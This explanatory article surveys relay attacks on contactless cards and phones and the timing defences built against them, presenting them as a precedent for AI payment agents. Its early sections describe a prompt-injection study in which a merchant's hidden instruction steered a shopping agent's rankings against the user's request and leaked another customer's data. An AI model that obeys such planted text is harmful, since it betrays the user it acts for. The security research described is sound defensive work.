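# Relay attacks on contactless payment as a precedent for man-in-the-middle threats to AI agents

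## Contactless payments, AI agents and the attacker in between

In a relay attack, an attacker forwards live messages between two honest parties so that one wrongly believes the other is nearby or is the party at the other end of its connection. The messages are genuine but travel further than the system's designers expected, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key or break a cipher. Researchers have demonstrated relays against several systems, including contactless bank cards and keyless cars. AI agents, programs that shop, book and pay on a person's behalf, now raise a related problem because they also prove what they are allowed to do by sending cryptographic messages through systems that other people run.

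In a relay attack on a contactless payment, a thief stands beside a commuter who has a bank card in her coat pocket. The thief carries a device that acts as a payment terminal, and an accomplice at a shop in another town carries one that acts as a card. The two devices forward all messages between the shop's terminal and the commuter's card. The card replies correctly because it is the real card, and the shop gets its money without the commuter knowing.

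Suppose a user asks an AI agent for basketball shoes to wear outdoors, and one merchant has hidden an instruction to the agent in a product description. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested this kind of attack on a shopping system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. No irrelevant product ranked first in ten trials with ordinary descriptions, but the merchant's product ranked first in all ten trials with the planted instruction, and in six of those the ranking plainly contradicted the user's request. The model is now old and ten trials are few, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents. The experiment also measured rankings rather than completed purchases, and a user of the system still had to approve the cart. But the signatures on the resulting payment documents stayed valid throughout, because the merchant had interfered with the choice before anyone signed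 it.

### What a contactless card proves

Almost all chip card payments follow EMV, a global standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. *SoK* (Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the published attacks on contactless EMV, reports that there are 12.8 billion EMV cards. In a contactless payment, the customer's card communicates with the merchant's terminal by short-range radio. The terminal sends the transaction to the merchant's bank (the acquirer), which forwards it through a payment network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card (the issuer).

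The merchant wants to know that the card is legitimate and that the money will arrive. Before releasing any funds, the issuer wants to know that its customer agreed to the payment. EMV uses a separate cryptographic mechanism to assure each of them.

The exchange itself consists of commands from the terminal and replies from the card. They first settle which network's version of the protocol to run. The terminal then sends the amount, together with a random number that it has just generated. The card returns its card number, expiry date and certificates, and supplies its cryptographic proofs. (Visa's version merges some of these steps so that the customer can take the card away sooner.) Four elements do most of the security work:

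- **The signature** is for the merchant. The card makes it with a private key, and the terminal checks it with the matching public key, which the issuer has certified and whose issuer a root authority has certified in turn. A valid signature over fresh data shows that a recognised bank issued this card and that the card is taking part in this exchange. The terminal can check it without going online. Some payments omit it, and versions differ in how much it covers.
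- **The cryptogram** is for the issuer. It is a message authentication code, a short value that only a holder of the right secret key can compute, and here only the card and the issuer hold that key. It shows the issuer that this card processed these transaction data. The terminal cannot check it and merely passes it on.
- **The counter** goes up by one with every transaction, and the card uses it in deriving the key for the cryptogram. An issuer that keeps track can notice a cryptogram that arrives twice or out of order.
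- **The terminal's random number** shows that the card's reply is new. A reply that someone recorded last week contains last week's number.

These protections depend on somebody carrying out the checks. Hofmeier and colleagues cite experiments in which many issuers accepted counters out of order, and in which an issuer did not notice a terminal repeatedly using the same "random" number. The EMV specification does not include the counter checks. Visa's version of the cryptogram also contains no details of the merchant, so the issuer relies on the acquirer to report who should receive the money.

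The four elements don't show where the card is or whether its owner knows about the payment, even when every party checks all of them. A PIN or a fingerprint helps with larger sums, but for small ones the system treats the card's nearness to the terminal as consent.

### How an agent comes to hold a user's authority

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions for a user. A chatbot can write a travel plan, whereas an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*). Typically the model reads the request, selects an action, receives the result and selects another. The user's instructions and the text that comes back from shops and websites therefore end up in the same input, so a product description can act as a command.

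The agent needs delegated authority to spend money, meaning the user's permission to act in their name within stated limits. In the crudest arrangement, the user gives the agent access to a shopping account with a saved card. The shop may be unable to tell the agent's choices from the user's, and the only limits are the user's instructions to the agent.

An access token gives an agent narrower access than a password would. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one program use an account held with another, the user approves certain permissions and the service issues a token for them, usually for a limited time. The agent never needs the password. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes proposals to extend OAuth with credentials specific to agents, so that a service can trace an agent's action back to the person who delegated it. Still, many tokens only give permission to place orders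 in general, without specifying a particular order.

A mandate is a signed record of what a user, or an agent within the user's limits, has authorised. Google introduced the best-known scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in 2025. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan et al., 2026) compares AP2's mandates, which are signed, expire and are tied to a particular key, to OAuth tokens. The difference is that an agent may use a mandate long after its user has left the session. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user either approves the finished purchase or approves constraints beforehand and lets the agent sign for a purchase that fits them.

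Other protocols cover different parts of a sale from AP2. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises the checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant authenticate the agent. It is hard to know how any of these protocols behave at scale. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed the current version of AP2 in *Beyond the Mandate*, but found no complete public deployment to study and had to build their own test system.

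### What the agent protocols carry

Before an agent pays for anything, it has to look up information and interact with other software. Two open protocols handle much of that traffic.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools. The application that runs the agent, called the host, opens a separate connection to each server, and a server offers tools to run, data to read or ready-made prompts. A tool call contains the tool's name and its arguments, such as a search query. The server returns the result to the host, which can add it to the model's input. Servers should receive only the context they need, not the whole conversation. The host enforces that separation and handles the user's consent.

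The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions. Each request now carries its protocol version and a description of the client, so any copy of a server can handle it. If a server needs a missing detail or a confirmation from the user, it returns a request for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. According to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main developer kits were downloaded nearly half a billion times a month.

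The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card is a public file that identifies an agent, lists its skills and gives its address and login requirements. A Message carries text, files or structured data. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a status, and an Artifact is whatever the task produces. The client sees the task's status and results but not the remote agent's model, tools or plan.

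*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs to buy an ingredient. The agent reads the restaurant's stock records through MCP and negotiates price and delivery with suppliers' agents through A2A. After it picks a supplier, a third protocol structures the checkout, and AP2 supplies a mandate, which is proof that somebody authorised the purchase. The A2A messages can carry this mandate.

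A purchase like this gives an attacker more places to interfere than a card payment does. An EMV transaction uses a radio link, a link to the acquirer and a network between banks, and Hofmeier and colleagues know of no practical attacks on the last two. An agent may deal with several tools and several other companies' agents before it pays. Ordinary web encryption protects the connections between them if the operators set it up properly, but it doesn't ensure that the company at the other end is honest.

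### Relay, replay, man-in-the-middle and prompt injection

People often use these terms loosely, and the differences matter because a defence against one attack may do nothing about another.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Check that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Forwards live messages between two honest parties | Is the other party nearby, or really at the other end of this connection? |
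| Replay | Records a valid message and reuses it later or elsewhere | Is this message new, and meant for this use? |
| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly sits between two parties and reads, forwards or changes their messages | Am I dealing directly with the right party, and has anyone read or altered the messages? |
| Prompt injection | Places text where an agent will read it | Is this text information, or an instruction from someone entitled to give one? |

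A fresh random number defeats a simple replay because the old reply no longer matches. It doesn't stop a relay, since the attacker can forward the new number to the real card and get a correct reply. Signatures have the same limitation. They reveal changes to a message, but a relay can forward every message unchanged.

Relay attacks differ little from other man-in-the-middle attacks, since an attacker who relays messages can also try to alter them. Hofmeier and colleagues classify relaying as a capability of the adversary rather than as an attack in its own right, because most of the attacks in their survey build on it. Several of those attacks also change unprotected fields so that a payment goes through without a PIN.

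Replay is already a known threat to agent payments. Lan and colleagues found ways to reuse mandates under the first version of AP2 or attach them to a different context. The April 2026 version added defences against replay.

Prompt injection fits the series least well, because the attacker does not have to get between two parties. The merchant in the shoe experiment was a legitimate party to the sale and hid the instruction on its own product page, so even a perfectly secure connection would have delivered it intact. Debi and colleagues call this indirect injection. They also tested the direct form, in which a malicious user types the instruction, and obtained another customer's data in two trials out of ten. The indirect form is the greater worry for someone whose own agent is shopping, because the text comes from a stranger and the user may never see it.

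### Which assumptions carry over

Card payments rest on the assumptions that secret keys stay secret, each approval is fresh, the reply comes from the expected device, and the bank and the customer have the same transaction in mind. Agent payments depend on similar assumptions, and designers of agent protocols have borrowed signatures, counters and expiry times from older systems.

A protocol for agent payments must also assume that the agent itself may act against the user, which EMV never had to assume about the card. A card runs a fixed program and doesn't choose what to buy. Hofmeier and colleagues do consider compromised cards, but they mean cards whose keys an attacker has extracted from the chip, which takes physical access and specialised methods. In contrast, text on a web page can be enough to make an agent misbehave. The AP2 specification therefore treats any agent that relies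 on a language model as a potential attacker, and it requires the screen where the user gives consent to work without a language model.

EMV has only ever approximated intent, meaning what the user actually wants done. Hofmeier and colleagues list intent among the properties a payment should have, concede that it is hard to formalise, and use PINs and the card's nearness as signs of it. For agents, *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) defines intent as a match between the transaction and what the user "actually intended or permitted". A user can permit a transaction without intending it, even when there is no attacker. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that an investor's agent put 72 eggs in a grocery cart although his list had no eggs on it. By the agent's account, he checked out the cart himself, which any shop or bank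 would recognise as permission for a purchase he had not intended.

AP2's introduction justifies the protocol by observing that payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Once an agent does the clicking, the question is which of the security assumptions behind card payments reappear and which have no counterpart. Defences developed for cards can help where the assumptions reappear. Others have no counterpart because a user's intent, unlike a card, cannot be physically presented to a terminal for testing.

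## Why a payment terminal takes a nearby card as consent, and how a relay exploits it

A shopper can hold a card up to a terminal, and contactless payment uses that gesture as evidence that she wants to pay. For a small purchase without a PIN, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The card's signature or cryptogram is valid, so a genuine card produced it.
2. The replies arrived over short-range radio, so the card is near the terminal.
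3. The card is near the terminal, so its holder is there too and means to pay.

The system's designers decided that a payment that passes these checks should count as one the customer wanted, and the terminal itself doesn't reason about the customer.

A valid cryptographic response is strong evidence that the card is genuine, because an impostor would need keys stored in the card's tamper-resistant chip. Receiving that response over the radio link is weaker evidence that the card is nearby. Contactless cards follow a radio standard, ISO 14443, with a nominal range of about 10 centimetres, so a response normally comes from a card within that range, but an ordinary terminal doesn't measure the distance.

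Nearness, in turn, is a proxy for what Hofmeier and colleagues call "cardholder intent", which no protocol can check directly. They approximate intent with two conditions: a payment above a set limit needs a PIN or similar verification, and the card must be close to the terminal. The second condition assumes that people who still have their cards normally hold them near a terminal only when they want to pay.

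A thief can hold a stolen card close enough to the terminal as easily as its owner can. Payment companies tolerate this partly for commercial reasons. Hofmeier and colleagues point out that refusing legitimate payments drives customers away, so a bank may lose less money by letting some bad payments through. The limit above which a customer must enter a PIN varies by country and network, and changes over time.

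### What a relay changes

When the thief and the accomplice relay the commuter's card, the card computes its signature and cryptogram over the shop terminal's data. Both are correct, so a genuine card did take part.

The error starts at the radio link. The terminal gets its replies from a device a few centimetres away, but that device belongs to the accomplice. The system wrongly accepts that the card is near and treats this as the commuter's consent, although she isn't in the shop and doesn't know she is buying anything. The thieves therefore don't have to fake her consent separately.

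Encryption does not prevent a relay attack. Hancke (2005), in *A Practical Relay Attack on ISO 14443 Proximity Cards*, considers a card and a reader that prove to each other that they share a secret key and then encrypt everything they send. An attacker in the middle cannot read the encrypted messages, but he only needs to forward them. Hancke therefore describes the attack as "not strictly a failure of cryptographic protocols".

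Designers can fix many other payment flaws by making the card sign more of the data. In August 2026, for example, TechRadar's *Experts warn expired credit cards can be brought back from the dead* reported that researchers had made a purchase with an expired contactless card. That attack requires possession of the card. The terminal reads an expiry date that the card's signature doesn't cover, and a signature that covered the date would expose any change to it. A pure relay doesn't change the data, so signing more of it wouldn't expose the attack.

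A signed statement of the card's location would help, but a bank card cannot reliably determine where it is. *Keep Your Enemies Close* (Drimer and Murdoch, 2007) rules out satellite positioning because it doesn't suit a card's cost and shape, and because an attacker can fake the civilian signals. But forwarding messages takes time, so a terminal that times the reply precisely enough may be able to detect a relay.

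### The chess grandmaster problem and mafia fraud

The idea of a relay is older than contactless cards. The mathematician John Conway described it in 1976 as a chess puzzle, and *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) retells it. A little girl has to hold her own against a grandmaster at correspondence chess. She starts games against two grandmasters, playing white in one and black in the other, and copies each opponent's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. She will either win one game or draw both, and she doesn't need to know the rules.

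Each grandmaster can correctly tell from the moves that he is up against a strong player, but he is wrong about who and where that player is. The moves are all legal, so studying them more closely wouldn't reveal the trick.

Cryptographers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had designed a protocol that let a person prove her identity by showing that she knew a secret, without revealing it. Shamir claimed that she could safely run the protocol a million times in a shop owned by the Mafia. He was right that the shopkeeper would never learn the secret and so could not impersonate her later.

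In *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (1987), Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio pointed out that a shopkeeper could impersonate a customer while she identifies herself at his till. An accomplice presents himself somewhere else under her name. The shopkeeper puts each challenge the accomplice receives to the customer and sends her answers back to him. They named this "mafia fraud". The customer and the person checking the accomplice's identity are both honest, and neither notices anything. In a later journal article, Bengio, Brassard and colleagues note that such frauds are open to someone taking part in the protocol as the verifier. In a card relay, the thief's false terminal has that role.

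Desmedt and colleagues acknowledged that the frauds would fail if every person had a unique physical description and somebody properly compared it with the person at the counter. But the scheme's security would then no longer rest on its mathematics. A contactless payment below the PIN limit includes no such comparison, because the terminal has no description of the cardholder.

Most writers use "relay attack" and "mafia fraud" interchangeably. Avoine and colleagues mention a stricter usage in which a relay attacker doesn't know the protocol and can only forward messages, whereas a mafia fraudster may also change them. The distinction is useful when judging the experiments that followed, because some forwarded everything unchanged and others depended on knowing which fields to alter.

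### Relaying a real card

Nearly two decades passed before Hancke showed that mafia fraud worked against contactless cards. His relay used two units, one that acted as a reader beside the victim's card and one that acted as a card beside the real reader. It worked at up to 50 metres, and the parts cost well under £100. The reader operated normally even though the relay delayed messages by 15 to 20 microseconds.

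In the experiment, Hancke relayed a smart card of the type common in door locks and transport tickets, and didn't buy anything with it. It mattered for payments because the victim of a contactless relay does nothing, notices nothing, and might not find out until much later. To relay an older card with metal contacts, a thief had to get the victim to put it into a false terminal or hand it over, but a contactless card switches on by itself when a reader comes close.

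Hancke considered keeping the card in a metal sleeve that blocks radio signals. The sleeve protects the card while it is inside, but the owner has to take it out for each use, which is inconvenient and gives an attacker a chance to attack.

### Paying for lunch and buying a diamond

Drimer and Murdoch showed that a relay could also defeat Britain's Chip and PIN cards, even though the customer had to insert the card and enter a PIN. Those two steps seemed to offer much better evidence of consent than a nearby card does.

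In one scenario, Alice puts her card into a restaurant's terminal to pay for lunch, and it displays a charge of $20. The waiter, Bob, has replaced the inside of the terminal, and it has no connection to a bank. His accomplice Carol is at a jeweller's, buying a $2,000 diamond with a false card. The jeweller's genuine terminal sends its commands to the false card, which relays them to Alice's real card and returns the real card's replies. When Alice types her PIN, Bob's terminal captures it and sends it to Carol, who enters it at the jeweller's. The bank approves the payment and charges Alice for the diamond, but she is never charged for lunch.

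Unlike the commuter, Alice knows that she is paying. She deliberately takes out her card and enters the right PIN to settle a bill, but the payment she consents to is different from the one her card authorizes.

The bank cannot see this. The cryptogram covers the details of the jeweller's transaction, the card's counter and whether the PIN was correct. From it the bank can correctly conclude that the genuine card was available and that somebody entered the right PIN. The card, the jeweller's terminal and the bank all have the same amount, $2,000. Only Alice believes the amount is different, because she read it on a screen that Bob controls.

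Entering a PIN shows that the cardholder approved a payment, but not which one. This is a problem for any system that treats a PIN as proof of intent for large payments, where the PIN is meant to supply evidence that the card's nearness cannot. A thief who forwards the PIN along with the card's messages can satisfy both conditions that Hofmeier and colleagues use to approximate intent.

Drimer and Murdoch trace the weakness to the card's lack of a display. A customer cannot see on the card what it is about to authorise, so she has to trust the terminal. She can't be expected to recognise a fake one, since Visa had approved 304 terminal designs from 88 vendors by May 2007. Security seals don't help much, because attackers can easily defeat many of them and few customers would know what to look for.

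The jeweller is better placed to notice the fraud. A glance at the false card the researchers built would have revealed its wires. However, shop staff had learned to look away while customers entered their PINs, and they seldom handled the cards. A shop whose goods cost little to supply, such as software, also has little reason to check carefully, because somebody else will probably bear the loss.

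The "electronic attorney", a device proposed by Ross Anderson and Mike Bond, directly addresses Alice's situation. The customer brings it with her and places it between her card and the shop's terminal. It reads the amount from the terminal's messages, displays it and waits for her to press a button. She uses a button instead of her PIN because a thief could let her make one honest purchase, note the PIN and reuse it to put through a second. Drimer and Murdoch liked that the device would belong to the person it protected, but they expected it to add cost and thought that banks might not accept it. They also discussed putting the card into a mobile phone, which already has a screen and keypad, but warned that malicious software could attack the phone.

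The diamond was an illustration, but Drimer and Murdoch built and tested the relay. In the laboratory, transactions went through reliably even with three seconds of added delay. They then used a portable version to complete a payment at a live shop terminal, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder. The BBC programme *Watchdog* broadcast a demonstration in February 2007. The British payments association said at the time that it knew of no criminal use, and Drimer and Murdoch suspected that thieves had easier methods.

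### Phones at both ends of the relay

The fake card used in 2007 was wired to a laptop in a backpack. In *Practical Relay Attack on Contactless Transactions by Using NFC Mobile Phones*, Francis, Hancke and colleagues (2011) replaced such equipment with ordinary phones. NFC, the short-range radio in many phones, can act as either a card or a reader. Other researchers had suggested that two such phones could form a relay without extra hardware, and Francis and colleagues made this work using only software.

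Using a phone also keeps the relay from looking odd to shop staff, since customers pay with phones all the time. Hofmeier and colleagues note that staff cannot tell a phone imitating somebody else's card from one making a normal payment. Distance was also no longer much of an obstacle by 2013, when Sportiello presented relays over tens of kilometres and concluded that a reader's operator could no longer assume that the card was nearby.

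All of these attacks still needed a device close to the victim's card. *Applying recent secure element relay attack scenarios to the real world* (Roland, 2013) describes an attack that doesn't require the thief to be near the victim. Google Wallet, an early payment app, kept the customer's card in a secure element, a separate chip inside the phone that does the card's cryptography. A shop terminal reaches this chip by radio, but software on the phone can reach it from the inside. Roland put a program on the phone that relayed messages over a wireless network between the chip and a device elsewhere that imitated a card.

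Google Wallet's PIN made little difference because the secure element never checked it. The app checked the PIN on the phone's main processor and then told the secure element to unlock. Any program with access to the secure element could send the same command, so the secure element could produce its proof without the customer's consent.

In Roland's test, the relay program was given access to the chip by hand, and the phone's user had to start the program and confirm the connection. In a real attack, a criminal would have had to get the program onto the phone and gain that access by exploiting a weakness in Android. Roland considered this realistic because researchers had found many such weaknesses. Google responded quickly, and Roland could not reproduce the attack on versions of the card software installed in June 2012. Existing users received the fix through updates.

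### A locked iPhone and a false ticket gate

Apple Pay normally requires a fingerprint, a face scan or a passcode before every payment, which should stop a thief from relaying the card in a phone in somebody's pocket. But commuters don't want to unlock their phones at a ticket gate, and in May 2019 Apple introduced Express Transit, which lets them pay there with the phone locked.

Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV relay protection*, investigated how an iPhone distinguishes a ticket gate from a shop and found that London's gates broadcast an unusual code. Any device that repeats this code can make a locked iPhone behave as if it were at a gate. The researchers did this while relaying messages between the phone and an ordinary shop terminal, altering a few fields on the way. If the phone's transit card was a Visa card, the payment went through. They tested amounts up to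 £1,000 at a time when the normal British limit for a contactless card payment was £45. The basic version succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, and a refined version succeeded every time. They used their own cards and didn't publish the code.

This was more than a pure relay, because it also relied on replaying the gate's code and changing messages. The comparison with other systems shows how much depended on those additions:

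| Combination | What a locked phone would pay for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Pay with Visa | Any purchase, at any amount the researchers tried | Visa did not check whether the user had unlocked the phone |
| Apple Pay with Mastercard | Only payments to transport companies | The card's signature covers the type of merchant |
| Samsung Pay | Only payments of zero, with the fare charged later | The phone itself refuses any other amount |

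The issuer already received the information needed to stop the Visa payments. The phone sends it a record of whether the owner verified the payment, and the cryptogram protects that record. Mastercard checks the record. When Radu and colleagues reported the problem, Visa confirmed that it did not check it. The researchers repeated the attack several times with large amounts on the same card, and no fraud system blocked the payments.

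Apple wanted Visa to check the record and to accept payments from locked iPhones only when the merchant was a transport company. Visa replied that the problem affected only Apple's phones and that Apple should fix it. The University of Surrey's *Visa and Apple Pay vulnerabilities leaves iPhone users open to payment fraud* attributes the weakness to how the two systems work together, and either company could have fixed it. The researchers also suggested that Apple limit payments from locked phones to very small amounts or to zero, as Samsung does. Apple declined because some transport systems need to charge the fare on the spot.

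Radu and colleagues used a program that checks security protocols mathematically to confirm that the proposed fixes would protect shop payments. They also found that a thief could still relay a locked phone's messages to another transport terminal with the same merchant category. Checking the type of merchant can't prevent this, because the phone is set to pay for transport and the terminal does belong to a transport company. The fixes address the altered messages but don't change the assumption about nearness. As of 2025, Hofmeier and colleagues still knew of no cards or terminals in use that had protection against relays.

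The Visa weakness was still open in April 2026, when the YouTube channel Veritasium showed the method taking money from the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee's locked phone. MacRumors' *Here's How Researchers Stole $10,000 From MKBHD's Locked iPhone* (2026) describes the process as complex because it requires specialised hardware and physical access to the phone. Daring Fireball's *Apple Pay Express Mode for Transit, When Used With a Visa Card* (2026) reports Apple's response that the issue lay with Visa's system and was unlikely to occur in the real world. Apple may be right that thieves will rarely use the method, but a payment from a locked phone still doesn't show that the owner consented to it.

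In October 2026 banks were still saying that every Apple Pay payment needs a face scan, fingerprint or passcode. IBTimes UK's *Can Someone Steal Money From Your Phone With Apple Pay?* (2026) adds that Apple's own guidance lists two gaps in this requirement. Express Mode is an exception, and many owners may not know they have it. According to Daring Fireball, it turns on by default when someone adds an eligible card, so a phone can pay while locked even if its owner never chose that setting.

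## Timing a card's reply to detect a relay

Distance bounding is a way to detect the delay that a relay adds. The terminal sends the card a fresh random challenge, the card replies at once, and the terminal measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the measurement puts an upper limit on how far away the card is:

d ≤ c × (t_round trip − t_processing) / 2

Here d is the distance between the terminal and the card, and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The round-trip time runs from when the terminal sends the challenge to when it receives the reply. The processing time is how long the card takes to compute its reply. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back.

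A terminal has to allow some slack, since cards don't always take exactly the same time to reply. Light travels 6 metres in 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so with that much slack the card could be 3 metres away, because the signal has to go there and back. With 2 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) of slack, the card could be 300 kilometres away. Drimer and Murdoch relayed Chip and PIN payments with three seconds of added delay, which is enough time for a signal to reach a card 450,000 kilometres away, farther than the Moon, and return. These distances are upper limits, because real relay equipment uses some of the slack to receive and resend each message.

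At 10 centimetres, a signal needs less than a nanosecond to reach the card and return. Nearly all the time the terminal measures is therefore the card's processing time, so the terminal has to know in advance how long processing should take. Avoine and colleagues point out that distance bounding, strictly speaking, detects unexpected delays, and the terminal infers from them that there may be a relay. They also warn against a heavy calculation during the timed exchange, because an attacker might make the victim's card run faster than normal and use the time saved to forward messages. Designers have usually kept the calculation trivial and the timed messages as short as possible, often a single bit.

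### From Brands and Chaum to cheap radio tags

Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first distance-bounding protocol in 1993, developing an idea of Beth and Desmedt. In terms of a card and a terminal, it works like this:

1. The card picks a secret string of random bits and commits to it. It sends the terminal a scrambled version that the terminal can't yet read and the card can't later change.
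2. The terminal sends one random bit and starts its clock.
3. The card combines that bit with the next bit of its secret string and returns the result immediately.
4. The terminal stops the clock, and the two repeat the exchange for n rounds.
5. The card reveals its string and signs all the bits that it received and sent. The terminal checks the signature, the answers and the times.

The slow cryptography takes place before and after the timed rounds, where a delay does no harm.

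An accomplice standing at the terminal has no time to fetch each answer from a distant card. He could query the card beforehand with guessed challenges, but its signature would then cover his guesses instead of the bits the terminal sent. The attack therefore works only if he guesses every bit correctly, which has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ for n rounds, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

Signatures require a lot of computation for a very simple chip. In 2005 Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn designed a protocol for cheap radio tags that omits the commitment and the final signature. The tag and the reader use a shared secret to prepare two lists of answers, and each challenge bit determines which list the tag must answer from. A thief who queries the tag early learns one of the two answers for each round. Half the time it is the one he needs, and otherwise he can guess, so he passes each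 round with probability 3/4. About 48 rounds reduce his chance of passing them all to one in a million.

Stajano, Wong and Christianson write that Drimer and Murdoch built their relay and also implemented Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. Precise timing was therefore possible for bank cards by 2007, at least in the laboratory.

### Why the payment networks chose looser timing

The payment networks' own proposals do not rely on single-bit rounds. One obstacle is that a card and a shop's terminal share no secret, so the card has to prove itself with a signature, which takes comparatively long to compute. Another is that existing contactless cards and terminals exchange whole messages, so timing individual bits would require changes to the radio hardware on both sides.

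The industry also saw little urgency. In *Do you know what you're paying for?* on Bentham's Gaze, Murdoch recalls that the banks accepted in 2007 that the weakness was real but argued it was too hard to exploit to be a serious risk. He considers the risk far higher for contactless cards.

In 2015 Tom Chothia and colleagues proposed PaySafe in *Relay Cost Bounding for Contactless EMV Payments*. The protocol was designed to fit within the existing EMV messages and to stop relays made from ordinary phones, which add a lot of delay. It sets only a loose limit on distance, but it raises the cost of a relay because a thief would need faster equipment to get past it.

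Mastercard's Relay Resistance Protocol (RRP), in the specifications since 2016, closely follows PaySafe. The terminal sends a random number and starts timing. The card returns its own random number and three time estimates: the shortest and longest it should need to process the command, and how long the messages should take to travel. The payment continues if the reply arrives within the card's stated maximum. Otherwise the terminal tries again, and after three late replies it stops the payment as a suspected relay. The card signs the random numbers and the estimates, so an attacker can't raise the limit without being detected.

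Visa's proposal ties the payment to a particular radio connection instead of measuring time or distance. When a contactless card comes near a terminal, it sends an identifier before the payment messages begin. Under the proposal, the card would generate a new random identifier each time and later repeat it inside its signed data. In a relay, the terminal first receives an identifier from the accomplice's device. This wouldn't match the identifier in the real card's signed data, so the terminal would reject the payment.

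That defence works only if the accomplice's device can't copy the card's identifier. Radu and colleagues showed that a phone can copy it if the phone's owner has administrator rights over its software. Visa replied that the proposal was meant to stop relays by unmodified phones. But a thief can choose which phone to use, and modifying one takes no special equipment. The terminal contributes nothing to the identifier and doesn't time it, so it accepts a copy sent a moment later.

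### How steady a card's timing is

Radu and colleagues found no bank-issued cards with RRP, so they bought a test card from a supplier. They placed it at six distances from a reader, from 5 to about 31 millimetres, and at five angles, taking 20 measurements in each position. People hold cards in all of these positions when they pay.

The time a card took to complete the RRP exchange varied widely and depended on the card's distance from the reader. The researchers also timed a simpler command from the radio standard, ISO 14443, that runs before the payment messages and requires almost no computation. In the table, the spread is one standard deviation, and the last column shows how far away a card could be if a terminal allowed that much extra time.

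| Exchange | Average time | Spread | Distance that the spread allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRP, first try | 53.0 milliseconds | 13.2 milliseconds | about 2,000 km |
| RRP, second try | 40.1 milliseconds | 15.7 milliseconds | about 2,400 km |
| Simple radio-level command | 1.12 milliseconds | 0.9 microseconds | about 140 m |

A few millimetres between card and reader thus affected the timing more than hundreds of kilometres of signal travel would have. A tight time limit will turn away customers who hold their cards badly, while a generous one leaves spare time for a relay if the thief holds the victim's card in a good position.

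The researchers then relayed the test card with a simple set-up. In three of ten trials, the reply came back within the range they had measured for the card without a relay. The slowest of the three took 77.05 milliseconds, while the slowest direct reply had taken 79.62. RRP allows three tries, so if each try independently had a three-in-ten chance of passing, a relay like this would get through about two times in three.

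That is a rough figure from ten trials on one test card. Mastercard welcomed the research but defended the repeated tries because they let a customer move a badly placed card. It also expected newer cards to be faster and therefore much harder to relay. This is plausible, although Radu and colleagues note that relays made from cheap equipment are getting faster too.

Their own proposal, L1RP, moves the timed exchange down to the radio level, where reply times vary less. The reader and the card exchange random numbers, and the card later signs both along with its payment cryptogram. To query the card early, an attacker would have to guess the reader's 32-bit number, with a chance of about one in four billion. The attacker also can't pretend that the card lacks the protection, because the card signs a list of its capabilities. A prototype completed the exchange in 1.116 milliseconds on average,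 with a spread of 2.3 microseconds. Sending and receiving the data took up almost all of that time, leaving little spare time for a relay to exploit.

Hancke's relay adds a delay of 15 to 20 microseconds. This would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in the RRP card's reply times, but it is several times the spread in the L1RP prototype's reply times.

### Faster relays and ultra-wideband

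All of these schemes target relays that receive a complete message, process it and send it on. A relay at the physical layer forwards the radio signal without decoding the message, so its processing delay can be negligible. Researchers have used such relays to open and start cars that have keyless entry.

Coppola, Camurati and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, argue that neither RRP nor L1RP would stop a physical-layer relay. They estimate that such a relay could span about 100 kilometres under RRP and on the order of a kilometre under L1RP. One reason is that a contactless card's radio spreads each symbol over a relatively long time, so a terminal can't tell precisely when a reply arrived. An attacker can also start forwarding a symbol before receiving all of it. Both schemes also depend on an estimate of how long each model of card takes to reply, which adds error.

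Radu and colleagues left such attacks out of their threat model. They accepted that specialist hardware might defeat L1RP, but knew of no demonstration at the radio frequency that payment cards use. The two groups largely agree on the physics but differ over which attacker a payment system should plan for. A defence against relays built from phones would remove the cheapest attacks, and in most places the PIN limit caps what a thief can take from a plastic card in one payment. Coppola and colleagues have a stronger case when the victim's payment device is a phone, because that limit may not apply.

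PURE, their alternative, uses ultra-wideband, a type of radio that many recent phones and watches already contain. It sends very short pulses, so a receiver can determine when they arrived to about a nanosecond. The payment still runs over the ordinary contactless link, with these additions:

1. The phone and the terminal use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open channel.
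2. They use the key to measure their distance by ultra-wideband while the payment messages continue in parallel.
3. The phone signs the values from the key exchange along with the details of the payment. This proves that the terminal measured the distance to the device that is paying.
4. The terminal blocks the payment if the signature is wrong or the distance too great.

This also solves the lack of a shared secret, because the two devices create one for each payment. In tests on modern phones, PURE limited the distance to about 50 centimetres and added 41 milliseconds to a payment time of roughly 630 milliseconds. The researchers had to design their own method of detecting the pulses, because others had shown that an attacker could make standard ultra-wideband chips report too short a distance. They calculate that the best-known attack of this kind would succeed against PURE with a probability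 of 2⁻⁴⁸.

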